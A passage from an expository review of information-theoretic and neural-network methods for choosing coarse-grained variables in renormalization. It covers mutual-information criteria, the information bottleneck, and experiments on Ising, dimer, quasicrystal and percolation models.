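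The theorem selects an operator, as the scaling analysis did, but the geometry of V, B and E determines which lattice quantity represents it. In this setup, the optimal H depends on the magnetization of one ring at the edge of the block, because the environment lies on that side, and not on the block average or a majority vote.

### When a summary loses nothing

Lenggenhager and colleagues proved that if the coarse-grained variables H keep all the information the block V has about its environment E, so that I(H:E) = I(V:E), then coarse-graining does not lengthen the range of the interactions in the effective Hamiltonian.

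The proof is simplest for a chain whose blocks are large enough that only neighboring blocks interact. The two blocks next to a given block form the buffer, and the environment is everything beyond them, to the left and to the right. Any correlation between the left and right parts has to pass through the block, so they are independent once the block's exact pattern is known. If the block's summary H keeps all the information the block has about the environment, the two parts are also independent given H. An effective interaction reaching directly across H would break this independence, so there is none. In two or more dimensions, the same argument applies to whole rows or planes of blocks, with the extra assumption that summaries that keep all the relevant information for single blocks also keep it for the whole row or plane.

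The theorem's premise is hard to satisfy because a block usually carries more long-range information than one spin can hold. Even decimation of the chain fails to meet it, since at K = 0.1 it discards half of the block's long-range information. Meeting the premise would require keeping both end spins of every block. Decimation still produces purely nearest-neighbor interactions, in line with the theorem's conclusion, but it does so because each surviving spin is itself a link of the chain and separates the spins on its left from those on its right. Lenggenhager and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point out that their condition is sufficient but not necessary.

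Bertoni and Renes give a more general reason to expect some loss. One can undo a perfectly lossless map, and physicists do not normally expect renormalization to be reversible in this way. In the chain, if one replaces a block of ten spins by its two end spins without loss, one can redraw the other eight at random with the right probabilities given the ends, and the restored chain is statistically indistinguishable from the original. However, *Renormalization group and long-range conditional mutual information in hierarchical models* (2026) makes such reversibility part of the definition of renormalization, and allows a coarse-graining step to discard only information that is internal to a region and uncorrelated with its surroundings.

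Lenggenhager and colleagues have no proof that, for imperfect summaries, interactions become simpler as H keeps more information. Instead, they studied the Ising chain at K = 0.1, using blocks of two spins and rules that give the two spins adjustable weights. For each rule they calculated the information kept and two measures of complexity, the strengths of the next-nearest-neighbor and four-spin couplings relative to the ordinary coupling. Among rules that depend strongly on the spins, those that kept the most information scored lowest on both measures of complexity. Decimation was the best of these rules and majority vote was the worst.

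They attribute the difference to the spins that the summary leaves free. Decimation holds every second spin fixed, so each free spin fluctuates by itself between two fixed ones. A majority vote holds only the sum of two spins fixed, and fluctuations in their difference can extend over several blocks and couple those blocks.

The pattern also held in chains with randomly missing bonds. An enumeration of every possible bond arrangement for 16 spins showed that neighboring effective couplings remained statistically independent where RSMI was largest. Both tests concern one-dimensional chains in which physicists already knew that decimation works, so they support the general claim only weakly.

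### The case for short-range information

Bertoni and Renes argue that a rule meant to prevent new couplings should keep *short-range* information, which is the information a block shares with its immediate boundary. They start from the fact that, in a system with local interactions, the block and the distant region are independent once the boundary spins are known. No rule applied to the block can change that, so new couplings can appear only among the boundary spins.

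For a chain with boundary spins B<sub>L</sub> on the left and B<sub>R</sub> on the right, they prove the bound

$$I(B_L:B_R\,|\,H) \;\le\; I(V:B) - I(H:B).$$

The left side is the information the two boundary spins still share once H is known, which is zero if there is no new coupling. The right side is the short-range information that the summary loses. A rule that loses little of this information can therefore create only a weak coupling.

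Like the theorem of Lenggenhager and colleagues, the bound gives a sufficient condition and can be far from tight. For decimation of the two-spin block at K = 1, the right side is 0.21 bits while the left side is exactly zero. The shielding argument also treats one block at a time and leaves the boundary in full detail. Once the neighboring blocks are coarse-grained too, their summaries may shield less completely than the original spins did. Bertoni and Renes say that more work is needed on the case where information is approximately preserved. In higher dimensions they apply the argument strip by strip, which requires the lattice to look the same in every direction.

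The short-range criterion partly overlaps with RSMI. All correlations between H and the environment pass through the boundary, so I(H:E) can never exceed I(H:B), and a rule with high long-range information has at least that much short-range information. Bertoni and Renes regard RSMI as a way to pick out what matters at long distances and the short-range criterion as a way to keep the effective Hamiltonian simple. They leave open in which models the two have the same optimum.

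Their criterion has a practical advantage, which is that it involves only a small patch of the lattice. They also proved that, under either criterion, some deterministic rule is always at least as good as any rule with an element of chance. This turns the search into a finite one. A two-by-two block has 16 possible patterns and each can map to +1 or −1, which makes 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, rules. For the two-dimensional Ising model they tried all of them, at temperatures from ten times the critical value down to about half of it:

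| Temperature | Best rule for a two-by-two block |
|---|---|
| Above 2.8 T<sub>c</sub> | Copy one of the four spins |
| 1.64 to 2.8 T<sub>c</sub> | Majority vote, with one chosen spin deciding ties |
| 0.95 to 1.64 T<sub>c</sub> | Majority vote, with ties always going to the same value |
| Below 0.95 T<sub>c</sub> | One value if all four spins point in a particular direction, the other value for every other pattern |

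The familiar majority vote with random ties fell well short of the optimum, and decimation did poorly near the critical point. So even for one model, one block size and one criterion, no single summary is best at every temperature. But temperature is a property of the magnet, so the changes in the table are no more arbitrary than the changes in the magnet's other properties as it cools.

The third rule in the table gives the same value to 11 of the 16 patterns, so it favors one direction, even though the magnet itself has no preferred direction above the critical temperature. Gordon and colleagues found a related effect in the information bottleneck, where the optimal H is guaranteed to respect the system's symmetries only if H has enough states. At the critical point, the bias makes little difference at large distances, because the leading operator in such a rule is still the spin.

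### Choosing a different relevance variable

In all of these results the relevance variable is another region of the same system, though the information bottleneck does not require this. Kline and Palmer (2021), in *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group*, worked out what happens with other relevance variables when all the variables have a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, a case in which the bottleneck has an exact solution.

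In this case, repeated compression has the same structure as repeated coarse-graining. An optimal compression with β<sub>1</sub> followed by one with β<sub>2</sub> is equivalent to a single optimal compression with β<sub>1</sub>β<sub>2</sub>/(β<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub> − 1). The quantity b = β/(β − 1) multiplies from step to step, like the factor by which the lattice spacing grows. For example, two compressions at β = 2 are equivalent to one at β = 4/3, and b is 2 for each separate compression and 4 for the combined one. The definition of b does not involve distances, so such a procedure could in principle apply to a system with no geometry.

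Ordinary renormalization removes short wavelengths first. Kline and Palmer tested whether the bottleneck does the same, using a field that fluctuates in space under the influence of a random external source. They took the source as the relevance variable. A wave in the field with wavenumber q (large q means a short wavelength) enters H at

$$\beta(q) = 1 + \frac{t + q^2}{\eta(q)},$$

where t is a fixed parameter of the field and η(q) is the strength of the source at that wavenumber. Suppose that t is 1 and the source is equally strong at all wavelengths, with η = 1. The longest waves (q = 0) enter at β = 2, and waves with q = 3 only at β = 11. As one lowers β, the short waves disappear first. The resulting cutoff closely resembles the Litim regulator, a standard way of removing short wavelengths gradually, and it becomes identical to it as the source becomes very weak.

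If the source is instead much stronger at short wavelengths, with η(q) = (1 + q²)², the longest waves still enter at β = 2, but waves with q = 3 enter at 1.1, so the order of relevance is reversed. Apart from the source, the field's energy function is unchanged. Kline and Palmer warn that this example behaves badly for a continuous field, and that the bottleneck strictly applies only to finitely many variables. Their Gaussian setting also leaves out the interactions that give the Ising critical point its unusual exponents. The example still shows that keeping the most relevant information does not by itself favor large scales. In another example, the optimal collective variables are not waves, and the label that orders them is neither a position nor a wavelength.

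Kline and Palmer read the theorem of Gordon and colleagues in this light, as showing that one *can* choose the regions so as to enforce the physicist's usual notion of relevance. Gordon and colleagues write that relevant features of data are meaningful only relative to a task, but they also see it as an advantage of the distant environment that "the system itself defines relevance". The mathematics supports the first statement. Once E is chosen to be a distant region, the probabilities of the microstates determine which operator is most relevant, so the relevance of magnetization depends, in a precise sense, on the question asked. The bottleneck does not require E to be distant. For a system that changes over time, V can be its present state and E its future, and in the Gaussian case the most relevant variables are then the ones that change most slowly.

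## Simulation experiments with learned coarse-graining

The mathematical results describe the best summary of a block, but finding it in a large system is a separate problem. Bertoni and Renes could try every rule for a two-by-two block, but a three-by-three block has 2<sup>512</sup> rules, or about 10<sup>154</sup>. Neural networks instead gradually adjust numerical weights, and they need only samples of the system's microstates. Most of the experiments used models whose macro-variables physicists already knew, which made the results easy to check, but one used a model whose macro-variables physicists had only conjectured.

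### Block spins and electric fields

Koch-Janusz and Ringel built their program from three restricted Boltzmann machines. Such a machine has a layer of visible units, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units, with an adjustable weight between each visible unit and each hidden one. The weights give every joint pattern of the units an energy and therefore a probability, much as the couplings of a magnet do. Two of the machines modeled the probability distribution of the samples, one for the block together with its environment and one for the block alone. The third machine did the coarse-graining, with the coarse variables H as its hidden units. Training adjusted its weights to increase an estimate of I(H:E), which the program calculated from the other two machines. The final weights form a "filter", a map of how much each site in the block influences H.

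For two-by-two Ising blocks and a single hidden unit H, all four weights were equal, so H follows the average spin, as in Kadanoff's construction. With four hidden units, each unit tracked a different spin, which is correct because four units can represent all four spins without losing information.

Every spin in a two-by-two block lies on the block's edge, so the match with Kadanoff does not distinguish averaging the whole block from averaging its edge. In four-by-four and six-by-six blocks, the weights concentrated on the edge spins, unlike in a block average. This fits the later theorem of Gordon and colleagues, in which the best H depends on the part of the block that faces the environment.

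The dimer model is a harder test because its large-scale variables look nothing like its microscopic ones. A dimer is a domino that covers two neighboring sites. Every site belongs to exactly one dimer, and all complete coverings are equally likely. One can find the macro-variable by hand by coloring the sites like a chessboard and drawing an arrow along each dimer from its black site to its white one. In a columnar arrangement, the dimers lie side by side in stacks, and the arrows in neighboring rows point in opposite directions and cancel. In a staggered arrangement, each row starts one site further along, like bricks in a wall, and all the arrows point the same way. At large scales, the average arrow behaves like an electric field.

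Koch-Janusz and Ringel used eight-by-eight blocks and two hidden units. One filter matched the vertical field E<sub>y</sub> and the other matched the sum E<sub>x</sub> + E<sub>y</sub>. Together they give the same information as E<sub>x</sub> and E<sub>y</sub>, since either pair determines the other. Koch-Janusz and Ringel had also added irrelevant noise, using pairs of extra spins that were strongly coupled to each other but to nothing else. The filters gave these spins zero weight.

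### Why imitating the data is a different task

In 2014 Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab claimed an exact mapping between renormalization and deep learning. According to Koch-Janusz and Ringel, the claim concerns networks trained to reproduce their data. This training minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the network's probabilities are from those of the data. Koch-Janusz and Ringel tested the claim by training an ordinary restricted Boltzmann machine this way on the noisy dimer samples. With few hidden units, the machine represented individual noise pairs and none of the dimer patterns.

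Using hidden units to track the noise pairs is a sensible way to imitate the data, because two spins that always agree take one bit to describe instead of two, and they sit in the same place in every sample, while the dimer patterns vary. But a noise pair carries no information about anything else, so it contributes nothing to the mutual information I(H:E). A physicist who kept these hidden units as the coarse variables would discard the whole dimer model in one step. When the machine had enough hidden units to cover all the pairs, further units responded to dimers, but mainly to patterns like the columnar arrangement, whose average field is zero. According to Koch-Janusz and Ringel, these filters are orthogonal to the ones that maximize mutual information, meaning the two sets have no overlap.

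One counterexample refutes a general claim, but it doesn't show that imitation never leads to the right variables. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also reject the opposite view, which they attribute to Henry Lin and Max Tegmark, that renormalization has nothing to do with unsupervised learning (learning without labeled answers). They argue that the connection depends on which quantity the training optimizes. The same samples and the same type of network gave different variables under different objectives, so the samples alone did not determine what the network kept. This is perhaps the experiment's most useful result for the question of objectivity.

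They then repeated the coarse-graining on the Ising model, reducing the grid from 128 × 128 to 16 × 16. Each round trained a new filter, replaced every two-by-two block with one spin and passed the smaller grid to the next round. They estimated the effective temperature of each coarse grid from the mutual information, using a calibration from the original samples. Grids that started below T<sub>c</sub> became colder, and grids that started above it became hotter. The starting temperature that separated the two gave T<sub>c</sub> to within 1 percent. The estimate of the exponent ν, which is 1/y for a temperature offset, was 1.0 ± 0.15, and the exact value is 1.

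These numbers confirm that the procedure works from start to finish, but they are weak evidence that it chose the right variable. Exact renormalization preserves the critical behavior whatever coarse-graining rule is used, as Koch-Janusz and Ringel note, so an ordinary majority vote should have given the same exponent. The filters are better evidence that the procedure chose the right variable, especially those for the dimers.

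### RSMI-NE

The original program was slow, and 128 × 128 was about the largest grid it could handle in a reasonable time. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* describes a successor called RSMI-NE, which is several orders of magnitude faster. It turns the estimation of mutual information into a matching task. Take K samples, each with a block summary h and an environment e. A "critic" network gives a score f(h, e) to every possible pairing, and training raises the scores of pairs that come from the same sample relative to the others. The InfoNCE bound then states that

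$$I(H:E) \;\ge\; \left\langle \log \frac{e^{f(h_j,\,e_j)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f(h_i,\,e_j)}} \right\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over samples.

Suppose K is 1,000 and the magnet is far below its critical temperature, so that each sample has one majority direction throughout. If h records the direction in the block, knowing the environment rules out about half of the thousand summaries. The chance of picking the right one doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, and the base-2 logarithm of that doubling is one bit. A poor critic would give a lower estimate, but no critic's estimate can exceed the true value on average.

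The coarse-graining network multiplies the spins by the filter weights, adds up the results and converts the total to +1 or −1. This conversion makes training difficult because a slight change in the weights usually leaves the output unchanged, which gives no indication of how to improve them. RSMI-NE therefore starts with a smooth conversion and gradually sharpens it. The critic and the coarse-graining network train together to maximize the same bound.

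On the Ising model, the best H had exactly 1 bit of information about the environment below T<sub>c</sub>, however wide the buffer was, because distant regions of an ordered magnet share only the majority direction. Well above T<sub>c</sub>, the information fell exponentially with the width of the buffer. The filter was uniform in the cold magnet, concentrated on the block's edge near T<sub>c</sub> and random in the hot magnet. The random filters show that the method doesn't produce a magnetization where there is no long-range information to keep. In an antiferromagnet, where neighbors prefer opposite spins and the ordinary magnetization is the wrong order parameter, the filter's signs correctly alternated from site to site.

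The same method worked on dimers that prefer to lie parallel to their neighbors. At low temperature these dimers settle into one of four columnar arrangements, and at higher temperature they enter a phase in which correlations fall as a power of distance. With two binary variables in H, the information was exactly 2 bits in the cold phase, enough to identify the arrangement. In the warmer phase it declined slowly, as a power of the buffer width. One can therefore find both the transition and the number of ordered states from this information, without choosing an order parameter beforehand.

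Separate training runs on the cold dimers produced different filters. Some broke the lattice's rotation symmetry and others its translation symmetry, but every pair of filters matched the four arrangements one to one with the four values of H. H therefore distinguished the same arrangements in every run, even though the filters calculated it differently. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* uses a second learning algorithm to recover the system's symmetries from this varied collection of filters, even when the data are incomplete. The paper also reports a successful test outside equilibrium, on the chipping model, in which clumps of particles move, merge and lose single particles.

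Success on solved models shows that mutual information peaks about where theory predicts, and that training can find this peak from raw samples. It isn't evidence of scheme-independence, because RSMI-NE and the older program maximize the same quantity. Known answers can also influence researchers' small decisions, such as how many hidden units to use or whether to trust a run, so a case without a known answer is a better test of whether the method can discover anything.

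### Dimers on a quasicrystal

In *Compression theory for inhomogeneous systems*, Gökmen, Biswas and colleagues (2023) studied dimers on the edges of the Ammann-Beenker tiling, which covers the plane with squares and rhombuses in an ordered pattern that never repeats periodically. Merging the tiles in a certain way produces another Ammann-Beenker tiling with edges 1 + √2 (about 2.4) times as long. Researchers had conjectured from earlier work that the dimers, like the tiling, look the same at successive scales, but they had no proof and knew of no mechanism. The usual method, sorting disturbances by wavelength, does not work here because the tiling is not periodic.

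Gökmen's team simulated 50,000 coverings of a patch with 26,177 vertices. They coarse-grained by two merging steps at a time, which rescaled lengths by a factor of 5.8 and turned each block into a vertex of the coarser tiling. They then lengthened the binary code for H until the information stopped increasing. Blocks that became vertices with eight edges needed four bits. Four bits allow 16 codes, but only eight occurred, each with probability 1/8. These eight codes form a ring in which neighbors differ in a single bit, and rotating the block by 45 degrees moves the code one step around the ring. The team therefore interprets H as a clock hand with eight positions, one for each edge of the coarse vertex.

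Three bits are also enough for eight codes, but in the experiment they preserved less information. Gökmen and colleagues conclude that the dimers have additional structure that fewer bits can't encode. That can't be quite right, because renaming the eight codes with three bits each would leave the mutual information unchanged. A more likely explanation is that each bit is the sign of a weighted sum. If the state of the block resembles a direction in a plane, such a bit records which side of a line the direction falls on. Three lines through a point divide the plane into six sectors, and it takes four lines to make eight. The eight positions may well be a property of the dimers, but the length of the code also depends on the form of the network.

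The most important finding was that each clock hand in the coarse tiling pairs up with exactly one neighbor, which is the original dimer rule at a larger scale. A vertex with three edges has a hand with three positions. When that hand pointed toward a neighbor with eight edges, the neighbor's hand nearly always pointed back. When it pointed elsewhere, the neighbor's hand never pointed toward it. The three-position hand pointed at its eight-edged neighbor with probability 1/8, which matches the probability of each position of the neighbor's hand.

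Four merging steps, which increase the length scale by a factor of 34 and produce blocks of up to 2,760 edges, gave the same result with even sharper pairing. Longer-range correlations also matched those of the microscopic dimers to a good approximation. Gökmen and colleagues take this as a demonstration of the conjecture, though the demonstration is numerical and covers only three scales, including the original.

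The method appears to have found more than the geometry of the tiling. The tiling is also the same after one or three merging steps, but there the best H at a three-edged vertex had only about half as much information and no distinct clock positions. Poor training is unlikely to explain the difference, because the four-step calculation succeeded with more variables than the three-step one. The pairing also remained when the shape of the blocks was changed. In a parallel study, Sounak Biswas and S. A. Parameswaran interpreted the large-scale dimers as alternating paths of microscopic dimers, which supports the learned variables without relying on a network. Physicists still did part of the work, since they used the conjecture as a guide to what to look for and recognized the binary codes as directions and the paired directions as dimers.

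The same team tried antiferromagnets on random graphs, which have no regular pattern. If a graph's vertices can be colored with two colors so that every edge joins different colors, then at low temperature all vertices of one color have spin +1 and the others −1. The researchers built graphs with such a coloring and disrupted it slightly by rewiring up to 7.5 percent of the faces. The filters recovered the original coloring block by block, and the team matched their signs where blocks overlapped to get an order parameter for the whole graph. It showed that this much rewiring lowers the critical temperature but leaves the order intact.

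Finding the best two-coloring of a general graph is computationally hard. With 5 percent of the faces rewired, the learned coloring scored about 95 percent of the best possible value. With more rewiring, its score eventually fell below 87 percent, a level that a standard algorithm guarantees. A simple local search found the best coloring on the tested graphs but took longer.

### Networks that start with more of the answer

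Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 gave the network more to begin with, so their success supports narrower conclusions. In site percolation, each site of a grid is filled with probability p, independently of the others. Above p ≈ 0.593, a connected cluster of filled sites almost certainly crosses a large grid. Counting filled sites in small regions isn't enough to determine whether a particular grid has such a cluster, because one missing site may break the connection.

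Alvez, Camagna and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Renormalization Group Flow for Percolation*, trained a network that applies one learned rule repeatedly. Each application turns a two-by-two block into a list of 32 numbers, until a single list describes the whole grid. They labeled every training sample with whether a cluster crosses the grid and which sites belong to the largest cluster. The training grids were at most 64 sites wide, but the network remained accurate on grids 1,024 sites wide. A standard network that did not reuse one rule at all scales performed about as well on the training sizes but much worse on larger grids. The first network therefore seems to have generalized because it reused the rule, a feature the researchers had built in.

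The network's predictions gave a threshold of 0.59295 and a ν of 1.338, close to the accepted 0.592746 and the exact 4/3. Any accurate classifier would reproduce both values, because the correct answers already follow the scaling law. The estimate of the exponent β, which here describes how the largest cluster grows above the threshold, was 0.179 ± 0.006, more than six error bars above the exact value of 0.139. Alvez and colleagues attribute the gap to the finite grids and to learning errors.

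*Dreaming up scale invariance via inverse renormalization group* (Rançon, Rançon and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to reverse coarse-graining by majority vote. The vote discards information about the original spins, so the network can't recover them exactly and instead generates plausible ones. It copies each coarse spin into a two-by-two block, then draws every fine spin at random, with probabilities that depend on the copied spins at and around its position. The smallest version has three weights: one for the site itself, one for its four side neighbors and one for its four diagonal neighbors. Applying the network seven times turns a single random spin into a 128 × 128 grid.

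At the critical point, the magnetic susceptibility should grow with grid width L as L<sup>1.75</sup>. The three-weight network gave an exponent of 1.805, and a version with ten weights gave 1.778. Deeper networks offered no significant benefit. The rescaled distribution of the magnetization had the same shape at every grid size, but the shape was slightly wrong. The generated magnets were therefore scale-invariant but not quite Ising magnets. Rançon and colleagues compare their network to the simple repeated rule that draws the Sierpiński triangle, a fractal made of ever smaller triangles. Repeating a simple rule can easily produce self-similar patterns, so power laws in a network's output are weak evidence that it has captured a particular universality class, which also requires the exponents to match.

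This network learned by minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which had selected the noise pairs in the dimer experiment. That problem did not arise here because the majority vote had already fixed the coarse variables. As a benchmark, Rançon and colleagues also applied conventional majority-vote renormalization to a million ordinary samples of a 1,024 × 1,024 grid. They obtained 0.997 for the temperature exponent y, whose exact value is 1, showing that a hand-made rule can still be more accurate than a learned one on a solved model.

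Shukla, Jayakumar and Lokhov (2025), in *Learning of Statistical Field Theories*, chose both the coarse-graining rule and the form of the Hamiltonian, and learned only the coupling strengths. For spins, their method fits the probability of each spin given the others, which avoids the sum over all microstates. They repeated the fit after each coarse-graining step to trace the flow of the couplings. In a two-dimensional theory with a continuous field, the flow showed a phase boundary consistent with earlier calculations.

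For the Ising chain, they took majority votes over pairs of spins, with random tie-breaking, and report that the learned flow matches the exact one. They state that the votes again form an Ising chain, but this is only approximately true. If t = tanh K is the correlation between neighboring spins, the correlation between the votes of neighboring pairs is t(1 + t)²/4, and between votes two pairs apart it is t² times that. In an Ising chain without a field, the correlation at two steps is the square of that at one step, and the votes satisfy this only if t = 1. At K = 1 their correlation at two steps is 0.343 instead of 0.349, but at K = 0.1 it is only a third of the value for an Ising chain. The votes therefore have longer-range couplings, as Lenggenhager and colleagues also found. A fit that allows only a nearest-neighbor coupling and a field will return values for those two however large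 the missing couplings are.

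## What the experimenter still chooses

RSMI-NE needs no Hamiltonian and no known order parameter, but before running it the experimenter must choose which microscopic variables to record, under what conditions to sample them, how to measure distance, and where to draw the block, buffer and environment. The experimenter also chooses what values the coarse variable H can take, which functions the network can compute and what quantity to maximize. If changing one of these choices changes the macro-variable, the system alone does not determine that variable.

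### Limits on the coarse variable

The experimenter usually decides in advance that H is, for example, a single spin with two values. Lenggenhager and colleagues worked out what this costs. If S is the filter's weighted sum of the block's spins, before its conversion to a value of H, the information that reaches H is

$$I(H:E) = I(S:E) - I(S:E\,|\,H).$$

The first term on the right is the information the sum contains about the environment, and the second is the part of that information missing from H. A vote over two spins loses information because the sum can be −2, 0 or 2, and a two-valued H can't distinguish three values.

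Lenggenhager and colleagues illustrate the loss with two toy models. In the one-dimensional model, a block of two spins sits between two environment spins, and each block spin is coupled to the one on its side. In the two-dimensional model, four block spins are all coupled to the same environment variable, which represents a slow fluctuation in the surroundings. The amounts are easy to calculate if the block spins don't interact with each other, each agrees with its environment variable three times out of four, and every environment variable has just two values:

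| Information about the environment | One dimension | Two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of one spin | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Exact sum of the block | 0.21 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Majority vote with random ties | 0.09 bits | 0.37 bits |

In one dimension, the two block spins carry information about different things, and adding them mixes the two together. The sum is still slightly more informative than a single spin, but a majority vote keeps less than half of the sum's information. In two dimensions, all four spins are noisy readings of one variable, so averaging them reduces the noise. This explains why Lenggenhager and colleagues found that decimation, which copies one spin, was better throughout their one-dimensional chain model, while the majority vote was better throughout their two-dimensional square-grid model. The difference disappears only when the block spins are so strongly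 coupled that they act as one. One therefore can't find the best H by finding the most informative sum and then compressing it.

The preference for a copy in one dimension therefore depends partly on restricting H to two values. With four values, H could record both spins and keep all 0.38 bits, so a choice between a copy and a vote would be unnecessary.

Lenggenhager and colleagues left open whether the number and type of coarse variables could be optimized too. Later experiments optimized the number by adding binary components to H until the information stopped rising. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* reports that one component is enough for the Ising model and two for the dimers. For the dimers, one component preserved half as much information as two, and a third was only a combination of the first two. One binary component was also enough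 for the antiferromagnets that Gökmen and colleagues studied on random graphs.

The experimenter can therefore read this number off the data, although "stopped rising" means that any further rise was too small to matter. At a critical point, every additional operator contributes an amount that depends on the buffer. In the cylinder calculation, shortening the buffer to a quarter of the circumference would cut the extra suppression of the local energy from a factor of 60,000 to 16. The count also depends on the form of the network. The clock hands on the quasicrystal, for example, needed four bits for eight positions. The number of states in use is probably a better guide to the system than the number of bits.

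The choice between discrete and continuous variables seems to matter less. For dimers at high temperature, the filters were the same whether or not H was forced to be binary. At low temperature, where the dimers settle into four distinct arrangements, binary variables mainly made the search easier.

The range of functions the network can compute is a more serious restriction. In the model where each Ising spin is the product of two auxiliary spins, a single two-valued variable H based on a weighted sum of auxiliary spins contains no information about the environment, even in a fully magnetized system. A network that can multiply the auxiliary spins together would find the magnetization.

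This choice can be tested, because enlarging the family of functions can never lower the maximum score. If a more flexible network scores higher, the simpler one missed some information. Gökmen and colleagues ran this test on the quasicrystal and found that nonlinear networks preserved no more information than linear ones.

### Choices that make little difference

Gökmen and colleagues first drew their blocks along the tiles of the quasicrystal, a choice that might itself have produced the result. They then repeated the calculation with blocks that contained everything within a certain distance of a vertex, and found the same clock hands and pairing. The result depends more on the size of the blocks, since blocks from one or three merging steps gave no clock hands. The random graphs have no natural blocks, so the team again defined blocks by distance.

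The design of the critic network also has little effect, according to *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation*. This is expected because the critic only estimates a quantity that is defined without it. The estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the number of samples compared at once, but this limit is about 10 bits for the batches of 1,000 used on the quasicrystal, far above the few bits being estimated.

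Sometimes infinitely many choices of variable are equally good. The same paper describes 500 training runs at each temperature on the dimer model. At high temperature, the runs produced pairs of electric-field components along axes at every angle, and all the pairs were equally informative. The lattice looks the same only after quarter turns, so this continuous symmetry belongs to the large-scale field. The data therefore determine that the field is the right variable but leave the choice of axes open.

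### Choices that change the answer

The method can rank only variables that can be computed from the recorded data. Suppose someone records only whether each pair of neighboring Ising spins agrees. This record determines every spin up to a flip of the whole grid. That flip reverses the sign of the magnetization but leaves the record unchanged, so the magnetization cannot be computed from the record. The leading large-scale variable is then the local energy.

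The choice of samples can have an equally large effect. Suppose half of the samples in a data set come from a magnet near zero temperature and half from a very hot one. Whether the spins in a large block are aligned shows which half a sample belongs to, which gives 1 bit of information about the environment. The majority direction gives only 0.5 bits because it is random in the hot samples. The best two-valued summary therefore records whether a sample is hot or cold, although magnetization is the best summary of the cold samples alone.

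Even at a single temperature, the learned filters can be mixtures. In the dimer model, the low-temperature filters identify the columnar arrangements and the high-temperature filters measure the electric field. Between these temperatures, the filters combine both kinds and change smoothly from one to the other, because both kinds of correlation contribute in a finite system. A statistical analysis of many mixed filters recovered the two pure forms, although neither appeared alone in that temperature range. The mixing is therefore not arbitrary, but a single run would not have revealed the two forms.

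The samples don't have to come from a system in equilibrium. In the chipping model, the best rule at every setting was to average the mass in the block, and the amount of information indicated the transition. However, *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* acknowledges that no theory yet explains what the best filters mean outside equilibrium.

The width of the buffer determines how distant the regions are that the filter should be informative about. With a narrow buffer, the best Ising filter concentrates on the block's edge both slightly above and slightly below T<sub>c</sub>. As the buffer widens, the filter above T<sub>c</sub> approaches the random one of a hot magnet, and the filter below T<sub>c</sub> approaches the uniform one of a cold magnet. Someone interested in nearby regions would therefore summarize the same block differently from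 someone interested in distant ones.

All of this depends on how the experimenter defines distance. The noise pairs in the dimer experiment were irrelevant because a noise spin carries information only about its partner. If the experimenter defined distance so that the partners fell in the environment, a copy of one noise spin would carry almost 1 bit of information about the environment. The electric field carries only about half a bit across a buffer four sites wide, so the program would keep the noise and discard the field.

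In a crystal, it is clear which atoms are close together. On irregular graphs, Gökmen and colleagues measure distance by counting steps along edges, then use the correlations between coarse variables to decide which blocks are neighbors in the coarse graph. The experimenter therefore has to supply only the initial notion of distance. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* proposes applying renormalization to artificial neural networks, where distance is harder to define. "Nearby" could refer to neighboring words in a text, related items in the data or similar patterns of activity inside the network. According to the paper, there is probably no single canonical scheme for the coarse-graining that such networks perform themselves. Different choices would typically lead to different flows, though some might converge.

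The choices of environment and objective influence the result most directly. Kline and Palmer could reverse the order of relevance by changing the relevance variable, networks trained to imitate the dimer data kept the noise pairs, and a short-range objective can favor different rules from a long-range one. An experimenter can correct the number of components or the form of the network by looking for a higher score, but can't correct the environment or the objective this way, because they determine what the score measures.

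### A criterion without a distant target

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) propose a criterion, informational closure, that doesn't involve distant regions. It applies to a macroscopic process Z that is a function of a microscopic process X. Z is informationally closed if, as *Emergence* (2025) explains, an observer can predict it without further information about the microscopic details. When a computer runs c = a + b, for example, the new value of c depends on a and b but not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors.

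One can test whether Z is closed by grouping together microscopic histories that lead to the same forecast of Z's future. Rosas and colleagues show that this is the coarsest grouping that keeps all the information in the microscopic past about Z's future. They compare it with a similar grouping based on Z's own past. If the microscopic grouping gives better forecasts, Z is not closed. This comparison is a kind of information bottleneck in which the relevance variable is Z's future instead of a distant part of the system.

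Closure and RSMI don't generally select the same variables. In a ring of four Ising spins at K = 1, the magnetization isn't closed if at each time step we pick a spin at random and redraw it with the probabilities set by its two neighbors. The patterns ++−− and +−+− both have zero magnetization, but the chance that it changes at the next step is 50 percent for the first and 98 percent for the second, so knowing the pattern improves the forecast. If every spin interacted equally with every other, the magnetization would be closed, because the number of up spins would determine all the probabilities. But in that magnet no region is distant from any other, and RSMI needs distant regions to select variables.

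Conversely, RSMI rejects the noise pairs, but each pair is perfectly closed if it evolves independently of everything else, because its future then depends only on its own state. The complete microstate and a quantity that never changes are also closed, but trivially so. Many variables can therefore satisfy closure, and someone who wants a single macro-variable needs a further reason to choose among them. Rosas and colleagues instead use a related condition, computational closure, to arrange many self-contained levels in a nested hierarchy.

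Closure also depends on a rule for how the system changes over time, whereas RSMI can work from unordered snapshots. The equilibrium probabilities of the Ising model don't provide this rule. If neighboring spins swapped places instead of flipping, the total magnetization would never change and so would be closed on any grid, but microstates with the same magnetization would keep the same relative probabilities.

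### Does the system define relevance?

Gordon and colleagues remark that features are relevant only relative to a task, but also claim that "the system itself defines relevance". The way they set up their problem supports the first statement better. They needed an E that would make the bottleneck keep exactly the information that matters to the renormalization group, and they adopted the region beyond a buffer, whose width they formally take to infinity. They already had a notion of relevance and chose the target to match it. This is a good way to prove that two definitions agree, but it can't show that the system itself determines the target.

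The claim about the system is still partly right. In the speech example, a person has to supply a separate transcript, which already reflects what people care about in a recording. The environment of a block consists of the system's own variables, and nobody has to label them. The same instruction, to keep the block's information about distant regions, also works for very different systems. Magnetization, electric fields and clock hands aren't specified in it, so the differences between these variables come from the systems, even though the experimenter decides to ask about distant regions.

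## Whether relevance presupposes an interest in long distances

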